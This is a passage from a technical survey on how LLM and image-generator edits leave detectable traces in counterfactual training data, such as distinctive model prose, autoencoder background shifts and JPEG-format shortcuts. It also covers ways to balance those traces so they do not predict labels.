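| Trained on | Crowd workers | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
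|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

Every figure is well above the roughly one-third expected from guessing. The classifier trained on human text did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on human ones, perhaps because GPT-4 used the same methods more consistently. All four writers had seen the same worked example, which may explain part of the overlap. Mixing models would still weaken the quirks specific to each model, such as Llama's mentions of celebrities, but it would not remove the quirks they share.

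Omissions can be traces too. The language models mentioned race and ethnicity much less often than the crowd workers did. If the model in our running example also tended to replace "migrants" with "people" when it made a comment harmless, the word "migrants" would become evidence of hatred in the training data.

### Recognizing a language model by its prose

The patterns in the hypotheses are tied to a label, but language models also leave patterns that appear whatever they are writing, and these can reveal the edited flag. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and trained a classifier to identify which model had written each one. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

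Much of the signal comes from word choice. ChatGPT favored "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". A classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy with punctuation and formatting removed and the words in random order. Changing a model's sampling settings, such as temperature, hardly altered its style. A classifier distinguishing two settings was right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A builder therefore can't expect much stylistic variety from running one model at several temperatures.

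In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with eight newer models and went further in trying to remove the signal. The table compares the two studies. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy in the first and 12.5% in the second.

| What happened to the text | Sun and colleagues | Modarres and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 81.4% |
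| Removal of formatting and punctuation | 95.1% | 67.0% |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 91.4% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrase, then removal of formatting and punctuation | not tested | 55.9% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | not tested |
| Summary in one paragraph | 58.1% | not tested |

The lower figures in the second column don't show that newer models are harder to recognize, because Modarres and colleagues used a simpler classifier and about 800 responses per model. Their removal step also cut words from the beginning and end of each response and put everything in lowercase. In all the studies, the signal survives a paraphrase.

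Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on the paraphrased texts instead of testing the old one on them. This makes their result less impressive as detection but more relevant here. A team that paraphrases its whole training set to hide the editor's traces will also train its classifier on the paraphrases, and the classifier can learn whatever differences remain.

However, rewriting a comment gives a model much less freedom than answering an open question, and the later study's results for rewriting are more encouraging. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth. It identified the model for 85% to 95% of explanations, stories and pieces of advice, but for only 35.9% of rewriting tasks. Short texts were also hard to attribute, with accuracy between 22% and 27% on 50 words of paraphrased and stripped text. Website comments are often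 shorter than that. Still, 35.9% is nearly three times the accuracy of guessing, and a classifier trained specifically on rewrites might do better.

### Which traces a small edit keeps

Telling two language models apart is also a different problem from telling an edited comment from an untouched one, and neither the hypotheses nor the chat responses were minimal edits. Someone who writes a hypothesis chooses every word, while an editor who changes three words of a comment leaves the rest the same in both versions. Most traces should therefore not survive in a minimal edit, except those in the replaced words.

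| Trace | What a small edit should do to it |
|---|---|
| Opening words, layout and sentence structure | lose it, because these come from the original |
| Length | mostly lose it, unless one direction needs more words |
| Stock words for a label, such as "sleeping" | keep it, because the editor still has to choose words that change the label |
| Words copied from the prompt's example | keep it wherever they can serve as replacements |
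| Tidy spelling and phrasing | lose it if the editor obeys, but language models often correct typos unasked |
| Clumsy or ungrammatical wording | possibly add it, because the editor can't adjust the surrounding words |

Workers who edited film reviews for Kaushik and colleagues often made a review positive by inserting words such as "great", which fits the table's row on stock words.

In three of Poliak and colleagues' ten datasets, the hypotheses are small edits of the premise. In the first, a rule replaced a pronoun with the noun it refers to, or with the wrong noun. For example, "People raise dogs because they are obedient" becomes a true hypothesis when "dogs" replaces "they", and a false one when "people" does. The second was made by adding or removing one adjective. On both, the hypothesis-only classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. In the third, a rule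 replaced a word with a paraphrase, or with a word that people had rejected as a paraphrase. The classifier scored 61.1% on this dataset, compared with 57.5% for always guessing the most common label.

Bad grammar seems to explain the difference. The bad substitutions produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". In a sample of hypotheses that the classifier had labeled correctly, Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, but only 20% of the others. The pronoun rule makes the same kind of change for both labels, whereas the paraphrase rule leaves a direction-specific trace because it produces ungrammatical sentences mainly when generating non-entailed hypotheses. Rules that make false captions for photographs can have the same weakness.

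On the four datasets where the classifier gained nothing, including those with the pronouns and adjectives, it gave every example the most common label. These are also the four smallest datasets, with 10,000 examples or fewer, so the classifier may have had too little data to learn a weak cue. The result therefore doesn't show that small, symmetrical edits leave nothing to find.

These results are also difficult to apply to hateful comments, where a writer's habits are harder to separate from the concept being labelled. In inference, a classifier that treats "swimming" as a sign of contradiction has clearly learned a habit of the writer, because the word is not contradictory in itself. But "valued members of our community" does express goodwill, so a classifier that learns the phrase has learned something true about harmless comments, though it is of little use on a website where hardly anybody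 writes that way. The partial-input test also cannot separate habit from concept as neatly as it does for inference, because a comment has no premise to withhold.

### Measurements on edited text

The most direct measurements of the traces editing leaves come from work on detecting AI assistance. In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on human texts and versions that language models had edited. Given a single text without its original, the detector estimates for each word whether a model changed it and by how much. It ranks a randomly chosen changed word above a randomly chosen unchanged one 88.5% of the time. Averaging over the words gives a score between 0 and 1 for the whole text.

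Bao and colleagues applied the detector to essays that existed in three versions: a student's first draft, the revised draft, and an AI edit. The two human versions averaged 0.01087 and 0.01089, while the AI edits averaged 0.594. The AI version scored highest in all 86 cases. Human editing can still leave traces, because the detector was trained to detect the work of language models, and BERT could often recognize the film reviews that crowd workers had edited.

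The amount of editing matters a great deal. Asking a writing assistant to fix any mistakes barely changed the scores, while asking for more detail or description changed them much more. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for peer reviews that GPT-4o had edited at four levels, from light to heavy. Good detectors could distinguish the levels, but lightly edited reviews were still hard to detect.

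A dataset builder can try to use the prompt to control how much of a text a language model changes. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) told models exactly how many words to change. Bao and colleagues' score rose from 0.040 to 0.183 on these texts as the share of words the models were allowed to change increased. A tight limit should therefore make edits harder to recognize, but it also makes incomplete edits more likely, since a model allowed to change only two words will probably replace a slur and leave the insinuation.

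These edits were corrections, polishing and rewriting, and none had to change a label. The scores therefore indicate how easy it may be to tell that a text was edited, but not whether edits toward "harmless" look different from edits toward "hateful". A builder would need to compare the two directions in the team's own data to find that out.

Rewriting can also change features of a text that are more closely related to the target concept than tidy punctuation is. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) examined what classifiers infer about the author of a text before and after GPT-3.5 rewrites it. After rewriting, the classifiers more often predicted that the author was older (a large shift) and had strong moral concerns (a medium shift). In hate detection, a more moral tone is a problematic off-target change because a classifier could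 easily mistake it for harmlessness.

Most of this restyling seems to happen in the first pass. According to *A Ship of Theseus* (2023), language models shift the texts they paraphrase toward their own style. The first paraphrase markedly reduced the accuracy of classifiers that identify a text's author, while later ones reduced it by only 3% to 4% on average. A single neutral edit should therefore be enough to give untouched comments much of the model's general style.

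People can remove some of the traces afterward, but not reliably. When professional writers edited AI-generated texts, Bao and colleagues' score fell in 97% of cases, and it fell most in the passages the writers had changed. In another collection, edits by human experts lowered the score in only 66.5% of cases. Teams should edit the rewrites for both labels in the same way, because editing only those toward "harmless" would add a new direction-specific trace.

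## Traces that generators leave in images

Most image generators slightly change pixels across the whole picture even when making a small edit, whereas a small edit to a comment leaves the rest of the text unchanged. If a generator removes the racket from a photograph of a tennis player, for example, the player and the crowd may look the same even though their pixels have changed.

### How a local edit changes the whole picture

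Inpainting tools fill a chosen region of a photograph with new content. The user supplies the photograph, a mask marking the region, and usually a text prompt. Most current tools use latent diffusion, generating a compressed version of the picture and then expanding it.

1. A neural network called the encoder compresses the photograph into a small grid of numbers, the latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the grid has an eighth of the photograph's height and width, with four numbers at each position. A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.
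2. Inside the mask, a second network starts from random noise and removes it gradually until the region fits the prompt. Outside the mask, the tool keeps the original latent.
3. A third network, the decoder, turns the whole grid back into pixels, including the parts that nobody asked to change.

The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder. Because the latent holds only about 2% as many numbers as the photograph, the autoencoder keeps what determines the picture's appearance and loses much of the finest detail. The lost detail includes sensor noise, the tiny random variation that a camera adds to every pixel. Part of that noise is a fixed pattern specific to the camera, which forensic analysts use to match photographs to cameras.

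Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain the loss with a standard result about variance. Let x be the original pixels and z the latent. A decoder trained to minimize squared error should return roughly E[x | z], the average of all the photographs that would produce that latent. The variation among photographs splits into two parts:

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)].

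The decoder outputs only the part of an image that can be predicted from the latent. Two photographs of the same scene with different sensor noise have almost the same latent, so the noise is missing from the output. This argument assumes that the latent carries almost no information about the noise and that squared error is the main training objective, although modern autoencoders have other objectives as well.

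Measurements by Nebioglu and colleagues support this explanation. They compared the frequency spectrum of the area outside the mask before and after inpainting. Passing the photograph through the autoencoder without inpainting produced 97.3% of the shift in the spectrum. Adding the denoising step while holding the latent fixed brought this to 98.9%. In standard inpainting, 43% of the total change in pixel values fell outside the mask.

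### What detectors read in an inpainted photograph

To test whether detectors of AI-generated images rely on this shift, Nebioglu and colleagues built 30,000 triplets. Each contains a real photograph, an inpainted version, and a "restored" version, in which they put the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask. The inpainted and restored versions therefore contain the same generated content. The photographs include faces, streets and indoor scenes, and about half of the masks cover less than 5% of the picture. All the files went through the same JPEG compression, so detectors could not use the file format to tell the versions apart.

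The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the 16 systems they tested, where guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Real vs. inpainted | Real vs. restored |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2 | 55.4 |
| DDA | 97.6 | 58.4 |
| B-Free | 97.4 | 81.1 |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6 | 55.5 |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4 | 54.8 |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6 | 56.2 |
| UnivFD | 55.2 | 55.0 |

Corvi2023 flagged 89.0% of the inpainted images but only 11.4% of the restored ones. UnivFD's performance barely dropped because it was already poor on inpainted images.

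Restoring the background also creates a seam where generated pixels meet original ones, which might also explain the detectors' errors. Nebioglu and colleagues therefore varied the generated content, the processed background and the seam separately. The last column shows how often Corvi2023 classified each kind of image as fake.

| Image | Generated content | Processed background | Seam | Called fake |
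|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | no | no | no | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder | no | yes | no | 91% |
| Original content on an inpainted background | no | yes | yes | 88% |
| Standard inpainting | yes | yes | no | 89% |
| Restored version | yes | no | yes | 11% |
| RePaint, which edits pixels directly | yes | no | no | 10% |

The processed background accounts for nearly all of the difference. Corvi2023 classified 91% of photographs as fake after they had passed through the autoencoder, though nobody had added or removed anything. Replacing the generated content with the original changed the rate by one point, while restoring the background lowered it by 78 points.

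The generated region also leaves a trace. Corvi2023 reached about 75% accuracy when given only the region inside the mask, compared with 95% when given only the background. The background mattered at least 36 times as much as the generated content for Corvi2023, DDA and the two commercial systems, but about twice as much for B-Free and a detector called SPAI.

B-Free is the exception in the accuracy table. Its developers trained it on photographs paired with generated versions of the same content, to keep it from learning irrelevant differences. Its 81.1% accuracy on restored images depends heavily on mask size. It detected 99% of the restored images when the mask covered more than 40% of the picture. When the mask covered less than 5%, it detected 51% of the restored images and 95% of the inpainted ones.

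Across all masks covering up to a fifth of the picture, B-Free detected 56% of the restored images, which Nebioglu and colleagues describe as a collapse toward chance. That seems too harsh, because the 56% covers only edited images. B-Free wrongly flagged only about 2% of real photographs, so its accuracy on a balanced set would be about 77%. It seems to use the background when it can and to retain some ability to recognize generated content.

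Ordinary image networks can learn the trace too. Nebioglu and colleagues trained four object-recognition networks to tell real photographs from inpainted ones. Three reached between 95% and 98% accuracy, and the fourth reached 82%. When trained and tested on restored images, the same networks reached between 63% and 75%. The trace inside the mask is therefore much harder to learn than the one in the background, but still learnable.

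Degrading the images did not reliably hide the background trace. The detector Corvi2023 still scored 80% after further JPEG compression and 77% after blurring. People did much worse than the best detectors. In a study with 153 participants, they judged 64% of inpainted images and 56% of restored ones correctly, so inspecting edited images by eye is a poor way to check for the trace.

A single setting can determine whether an edited image carries the background trace. The diffusers software leaves the trace by default, but an option that inpaints only a crop around the mask largely avoids it, lowering Corvi2023's accuracy from 95% to 57%. Photoshop's Generative Fill also preserves the background, and Corvi2023 scored 58% on its output. Some commercial editors redraw the whole image and do not accept a mask. Nebioglu and colleagues could not test these editors, but they expect the trace to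 be at least as strong.

The evidence on newer generators is less consistent. Nebioglu and colleagues report that FLUX.1, whose latent has 16 numbers per position instead of four, alters the background less than Stable Diffusion does. The detector Corvi2023 reached 88% accuracy on photographs inpainted with FLUX.1. But in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) found that the same detector recognized only 3% of images that FLUX.1 had generated from scratch. Differences in the task or in image processing may explain the gap, but success with one generator is poor evidence that a detector will work on another.

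### How little difference a network needs

Rajan and colleagues deliberately used the autoencoder's trace. They passed 179,257 real photographs through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model and trained a network to tell the photographs from their reconstructions. Because they did no denoising, each reconstruction had the same content, size and shape as its photograph and looked nearly identical to it. In this report's terms, each reconstruction is a neutral edit.

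The network learned the difference well enough to recognize kinds of images that were not in its training data. It correctly identified 95% to 100% of fully generated images from each of six generators or generator families, and 99.9% of real images. This works because a latent diffusion model uses a decoder as its last step, whatever it generates.

Training on reconstructions also worked with little data. Rajan and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of real images. After training on 1,000 photographs and their reconstructions, it caught 83% of the generated images, and with 10,000 pairs it caught 98%. A detector trained with Corvi2023's method, which uses fully generated images that match the photographs less closely, caught 47% and 88% with the same amounts of data. Sets of counterfactual pairs are often about this size, including the film reviews of Kaushik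 and colleagues.

Rajan and colleagues also trained a network without using photographs. It learned to tell 100,000 abstract patterns, drawn by short computer programs, from their reconstructions. The network then identified at least 98% of the generated pictures from each source, though it recognized only 85% of real photographs as real. A network can evidently learn the decoder's trace without learning anything about what pictures usually show.

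Close alignment makes small differences between images easier for a network to find, including unwanted ones. In one version of the training, each photograph appeared in the same batch as its reconstruction, with an identical crop. This raised detection of images from a generator called Playground from 95% to 99.5%. In a counterfactual pair, close alignment should help a classifier find the racket, but it may also help it find the decoder's trace.

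Even these pairs contained an unintended difference. Some of the photographs had gone through WebP compression before their collectors saved them as PNG files, and the reconstructions did not fully reproduce the compression artifacts, so the detector learned to treat WebP compression as a sign that an image was real. In *Stay-Positive*, Rajan and Lee (2025) confirmed the cause by training without those photographs, which greatly reduced the problem.

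Rajan and Lee also show that a network can learn marks of untouched images as well as marks of generated ones. They retrained the last layer of two detectors so that features could count as evidence that an image was fake, but not that it was real. This greatly improved the detection of partly inpainted photographs. On the least heavily inpainted group, the average precision of the detector of Rajan and colleagues rose from 50% to almost 100%. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fake images above real ones. Before the retraining, the real parts of each picture had apparently counted as evidence against editing. In the same way, a racket classifier could learn that intact sensor noise means "racket", without learning any specific mark of the generator.

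### File format and image size

The WebP problem came from how people had stored the photographs, and more obvious versions of it are common. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined six collections of images used to train detectors. In all of them, the generated images were PNG files, a lossless format, while all or most of the real photographs had been JPEG-compressed, which discards detail and leaves faint block patterns.

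Grommelt and colleagues then used one of these collections, GenImage, to test whether detectors had learned the format. Compressing its generated images made detectors classify them as real. But compression could also have had this effect by destroying the traces of generation, so they tested real photographs that had never been compressed. A detector trained on images from Midjourney classified 80.5% of these as real. This rose to 94.8% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. Real photographs contain no traces of generation for compression to destroy, so the detector must have been treating compression itself as a sign of a real image.

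Image size was also a cue. Each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size, while the photographs vary in size. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images they had trained on. Resizing every image to the same dimensions does not solve this, because shrinking an image a lot leaves different marks from shrinking it a little. Rajan and colleagues found such a shortcut in the detector Corvi2023. Only its real training images had been scaled down, and it was much less likely to label generated images as fake after they had been shrunk.

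Grommelt and colleagues retrained a standard network on real and generated images with the same JPEG quality and similar sizes. Its average accuracy across the generators in GenImage rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the new training set was less than a quarter as large. Differences in JPEG quality and size had apparently kept the network from learning more useful cues.

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, produced the same kind of error on purpose. They trained one type of classifier on 800 real and 800 generated images, varying which images were compressed. When only the real training images were compressed, compressing a new image moved its score toward "real" by about half of the full scale on average. When only the generated ones were compressed, compressing a new image moved its score toward "fake". When both kinds received random amounts of compression, the average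 shift was less than a tenth of the scale.

The problem persists in recent work. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prepared real and generated images in four formats and swapped the formats between the two classes. This changed the performance of eight of ten trained detectors by 5.7 to 35.7 points on a 100-point scale. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) discovered after their main experiments that the real and generated faces in one of their test sets had different JPEG settings. In the sample they checked, the file header alone separated the classes. They concluded that they could not tell how much of their best detector's near-perfect result came from compression.

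However, a difference in format doesn't always inflate a score. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, studied detectors that use existing networks without further training. Giving all the images the same final compression barely changed the results on otherwise undegraded images. It affected the robustness results more, removing about half of one detector's apparent improvement under heavy compression. *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) tests a detector on a mix of JPEG and TIFF files of authentic and tampered photographs. Restricting the test to JPEG files raised the detector's score from 0.971 to 0.990, where 1 is perfect.

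The team with the tennis photographs could easily create the same problem by downloading the originals as JPEG files of many sizes and receiving the edited versions as PNG files of one size. Saving everything as JPEG would remove the most obvious difference, but the originals would then have been compressed twice and the edited versions only once since leaving the decoder. Grommelt and colleagues point out that a second round of JPEG compression leaves its own marks.

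### From detecting edits to recognizing rackets

A forensic detector is meant to determine whether an image came from a generator, so the decoder's trace is legitimate evidence, even if it doesn't show which part of the image changed. The detector's task is to predict the edited flag E from the earlier calculations. A racket classifier should ignore E, because its label depends on whether the image contains a racket, regardless of what software processed it.

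Ricker and colleagues note that a well-trained object recognizer still recognizes a cow in a compressed or resized picture. Learning such low-level marks usually does little to improve object recognition, because in most collections the marks have little to do with the label. Counterfactual pairs can link the two. If the team only removes rackets, the decoder's trace predicts the label perfectly, just as the edited flag did for the hateful comments and their harmless rewrites. On ordinary photographs, a classifier that relied on the trace would tend to report a racket in every picture, including those of players with empty hands.

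Adding rackets to other photographs would help, because the decoder processes the background in much the same way whatever the prompt asks for, so its trace mainly reveals E and not the direction of the edit. But the trace could still be a cue when combined with the setting, such as a tennis court. The generated region may also leave a trace specific to the direction of the edit, since removing a racket requires generating background, while adding one requires generating an object.

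A high detection score shows that a network can detect E in the images, but not that a racket classifier will do so. Detectors are trained with E as the label, and their designers often choose networks and image processing that preserve fine detail. A racket classifier has another cue, the racket itself, which predicts its label perfectly. Hermann and colleagues' findings on availability suggest that which cue the classifier uses depends on which is easier to extract. A large racket in the middle of the picture may well be easier to extract than faint changes in noise. The risk is probably greater for a subtle target, such as an early sign of disease in a medical scan, especially if the decoder's trace covers the whole image.

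Common ways of building a classifier offer little protection against learning compression as a cue. In experiments by Grommelt and colleagues, the network learned JPEG compression even though every image was first shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for object recognition. Starting from a pretrained network doesn't remove the cue either. Xu and colleagues found that compressed and uncompressed images are almost perfectly separable in the output of general-purpose image encoders, so a classifier built on such an encoder may have access to the cue from the start.

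A low score from an existing detector is weak evidence that edited images contain no marks a classifier could learn. Nebioglu and colleagues tested several detectors on restored images, and none except B-Free exceeded 60%, but a network trained on such images reached 75%. The detector of Rajan and colleagues recognized nearly all images from several generators but only 10% of those from FLUX.1, whose decoder leaves different marks. A racket classifier trains on the team's own edited images, so it can learn whatever marks that editor leaves, including ones that no existing detector was trained on.

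## Building pairs whose traces say nothing about the label

Every kind of editor discussed so far can leave traces, so a builder has to arrange the data so that the traces don't help predict the label. Let T be a trace, Y the label, and B any other content that is not part of the target concept, such as a mention of migrants. The aim is

P(Y | T, B) = P(Y).

The table lists six controls in roughly the order a builder would apply them. None of them guarantees this result alone.

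| Control | What it assumes | Main cost | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit both labels | traces are the same in both directions | somebody has to write the unwanted kind of example | joint cues |
| Add neutral edits | they look like flips and keep the concept | more editing, less untouched data | small shifts in the concept |
| Spread several editors over the labels | editors don't share habits tied to a label | more prompts to write and check | shared habits |
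| Put back untouched words or pixels | the wanted change has clear limits | masks or word alignment | traces inside the edit, and seams |
| Save all files alike | no earlier processing shows through | some lost detail | marks of earlier compression |
| Have a model check each edit | it recognizes the concept as people do | another model call per edit | patterns across many examples |

### Editing both labels

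If the editor produces equal numbers of examples with each label, knowing that an example was edited does not by itself help predict its label. For the team with the hateful comments, this means asking a language model to write hateful comments. The model may refuse, and the researchers who edited memes avoided this step on principle.

If there are more than two labels, the edited examples have to cover all of them. *SALAD* (2025) uses a language model to turn entailment examples into contradictions and vice versa, but leaves out the third inference label, "neutral". If a builder added such edits to the training data under their new labels, no edited example would be neutral, so any sign of editing would rule out that label.

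The same principle applies to reward models, which learn from pairs of answers in which one is better. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash improve weak answers and worsen good ones, changing one quality at a time, so the edited answer is sometimes the better one and sometimes the worse.

### Giving a visible trace even odds

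Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, set an explicit target for how often a trace should occur with each label. The object-detection network they studied on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, recognized 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without them.

SPIRE adds edited copies of photographs to weaken or remove the correlation between rackets and people. It removes an object by covering it with a grey box, and adds one by pasting in its pixels from another photograph. It aims for P(racket | artifact) = 0.5, where the artifact is a grey box or a pasted object. If SPIRE only covered the people in photographs that also contain a racket, every photograph with a grey box would contain a racket. P(racket | grey box) would then be 1, and the network could learn to use the box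 to predict a racket.

Plumb and colleagues illustrate the rule with 200 photographs. Half contain the target object, and half contain the other object. In the table, p is the share of photographs with a person that also contain a racket.

| Contents | p = 0.9, before | p = 0.9, after | p = 0.1, before | p = 0.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
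| Person only | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 |

When p is 0.9, SPIRE makes each possible change with probability (2p − 1)/2p, or about 44%, which gives 40 copies for each of four changes:

- It covers the person in 40 photographs that have both, which leaves only a racket.
- It covers the racket in 40 photographs that have both, which leaves only a person.
- It pastes a racket into 40 photographs that have neither.
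- It pastes a person into 40 photographs that have neither.

Rackets and people are then independent. Half of the 80 photographs with a grey box contain a racket, as do half of the 80 with a pasted object, so the rule works. An earlier method by Shetty and colleagues, which removes either the racket or the person at random, would leave rackets and people correlated. With the same 200 photographs, 62% of those with a person would contain a racket, compared with 33% of those without one.

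When p is 0.1, the rare photographs are those with both objects and those with neither. SPIRE can create more photographs with both only by pasting an object in, and more with neither only by covering an object up. All 80 photographs with a pasted object therefore contain a racket, and none of the 80 with a grey box do. Rackets and people are independent again, but a model can now predict the label from either artifact.

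### What the rule misses when it succeeds

Even when p is 0.9, the network can determine the label from the artifacts if it also detects whether there is a person. The counts follow from the four changes.

| Photographs, p = 0.9 | Racket | No racket | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, person | 90 | 10 | racket |
| Untouched, no person | 10 | 90 | no racket |
| Grey box, person | 0 | 40 | no racket |
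| Grey box, no person | 40 | 0 | racket |
| Pasted object, person | 0 | 40 | no racket |
| Pasted object, no person | 40 | 0 | racket |

The box alone predicts the label correctly half of the time, as does the person alone. The box, the person and the pasted objects together identify the label in 340 of the 360 photographs (94%). The hateful comments had the same kind of joint cue. It arises here because SPIRE uses edits only to fill the rare combinations, so an edited photograph with a person never has a racket.

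To close this gap, a builder would have to balance the artifacts over every combination of racket and person. One way is to give every photograph both artifacts, by covering an empty patch if it has no box and pasting in an unrelated object if it has no pasted object. The presence of either artifact would then not distinguish one photograph from another, though the position of a box could still show what it was hiding. But the network would train only on edited photographs.

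Whether a network would learn the joint cue depends partly on how many of its layers the builder retrains. Plumb and colleagues mostly retrained only the last layer of an existing network. That layer is linear, so it can use the joint cue only if earlier layers already represent the combination. In a test with bottles and people, retraining only the last layer gave 70.4% accuracy with grey boxes and 70.2% with inpainting. Retraining the whole network gave 69.4% and 68.2%. The whole network may have scored lower because it learned some of the artifacts, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Grey boxes did no worse than inpainting despite being more obvious, so how natural an edit looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

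### How well SPIRE worked

For a controlled benchmark, Plumb and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 photographs for 13 pairs of objects, with p ranging from 0.025 to 0.975. They dropped five pairs for which a strong positive correlation did little harm. They measured accuracy only on natural photographs, so recognizing artifacts could not help a network, and weighted the results as if the two objects were independent. SPIRE was the most accurate of six methods when p was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. No method made much difference when p was 0.4 or 0.6.

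The success at low values of p is surprising because every edited photograph at those values has an artifact that reveals the label. A network that relied entirely on the artifacts would have learned little about the objects from those photographs and would probably not have improved.

Another experiment tested a harder case, a network that told runways from streets partly by looking for airplanes. No simple edit turns a runway into a street, so SPIRE covered airplanes with grey boxes wherever they appeared and added airplanes to all the other images. The grey boxes then indicated a runway as strongly as airplanes had. Even so, average precision on the balanced distribution rose from 48.9% to 83.2%. A predictive artifact evidently does not always cancel the benefit of an edit, at least when only the last layer can adapt.

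The gains on the whole of COCO were smaller. Plumb and colleagues checked about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which covering one object changed the network's prediction about the other at least 40% of the time. Correcting for these pairs raised average precision on the balanced distribution from 46.2% to 47.3%, but lowered it on ordinary photographs from 64.1% to 63.7%. The accuracy gap between photographs with and without the misleading object shrank by 14% where the target object was present and by 28% where it was absent. Average precision also rose on two outside collections that show objects in unusual settings, from 38.9% to 41.3% on UnRel and from 20.3% to 20.7% on SpatialSense, though the SpatialSense gain is within the variation between runs.

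COCO also shows that 0.5 is not always the right target. Only 3% of its photographs contain a tennis racket, so if half of the photographs with a box contain a racket, the box is strong evidence of one. Plumb and colleagues considered using the label's overall frequency instead, which would make box and label independent. They chose 0.5 because it penalizes a network more for relying on boxes, and because none of their test photographs contain boxes. Tidy prose and compression marks, however, do occur where people use classifiers, so the label's overall frequency is the safer target for traces like these.

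### Neutral edits

Neutral edits, which keep the label, can replace the originals or be added alongside them. Suppose the team has 1,000 hateful comments and 1,000 harmless rewrites. If it adds 1,000 neutral edits of the hateful comments, the edited comments are evenly split between hateful and harmless, but every unedited comment is still hateful. Replacing the originals with the neutral edits solves this, but the model then trains on no unedited text.

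Neutral edits also have to resemble flips, so correcting the grammar is not enough. A better neutral edit changes about as many words as a flip, but for a reason unrelated to hatred, such as moving the complaint from schools to parks. For the tennis photographs, the team could inpaint a racket-sized patch of empty wall in pictures where the racket stays.

The best evidence on neutral edits comes from reward models. Srivastava and colleagues trained one version on edits that changed an answer's quality, and others on those edits plus neutral pairs, which they labeled as ties. They tried three kinds of neutral pair:

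- A paraphrase of an answer, paired with the original.
- A weak answer rewritten to match the content of a better one, paired with the better one.
- Two existing answers of different quality, placed under an unrelated question so that neither is relevant.

Every version with neutral pairs did better than the one without them. Unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, a general test, and matched content worked best on reWordBench, which tests whether rewording the input changes the model's ranking. These tests cover sensitivity to wording in general, so they don't isolate the editor's traces.

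Srivastava and colleagues describe two weaknesses of paraphrases. A change of style can alter the content by accident, and the styles a paraphraser produces may not resemble those in the text a model is used on. Because of the first weakness, a more courteous paraphrase of a hateful comment could also be less hateful, though the team still labels it "hateful". The unrelated question avoids both problems because it needs no further rewriting. It works only where the label depends on how two texts relate, so it can't be used for hateful comments, which have no second text to swap. In natural language inference, a builder could attach an unrelated hypothesis to both versions of an edited premise and label both examples "neutral". But the premise and hypothesis would then share few words, and a model could learn to use that as a shortcut.

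### Rewriting twice

Another way to produce a neutral edit is to flip a text and then flip it back. Reber and colleagues developed this method to measure how much an attribute of a text, such as length or sentiment, affects a reward model's score.

Let w be 1 if a text has the attribute and 0 if it does not. Let R(y) be the score of text y, leaving out the prompt for simplicity, and Re(y, w) a rewrite of y that gives the attribute the value w. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect, which is how much the score would change on average if the attribute changed and nothing else did. Comparing an original with its rewrite gives a biased answer if the editor also corrects typos. Reber and colleagues compare the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite:

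- If w = 1, the difference is R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).
- If w = 0, the difference is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The estimate is the average of these differences over all texts. Both sides have gone through the editor, so the effect of corrected typos cancels out.

They prove that, under two main assumptions, the estimate is correct on average and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of texts. They state these assumptions by dividing a text into the target attribute W, the features Z that rewriting never changes, and the features ξ that it may change.

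1. After any rewrite, ξ comes from the same distribution, whichever way the editor changed the attribute.
2. The score is a sum, R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ), so the effect of the off-target features does not depend on the attribute or on the rest of the text.

The second assumption implies that the difference in scores splits into a part due to W and a part due to ξ. The first implies that the part due to ξ has the same expected value on both sides, so it cancels in the average. Reber and colleagues present the theorem as proof that the method can work, and don't claim that the assumptions usually hold.

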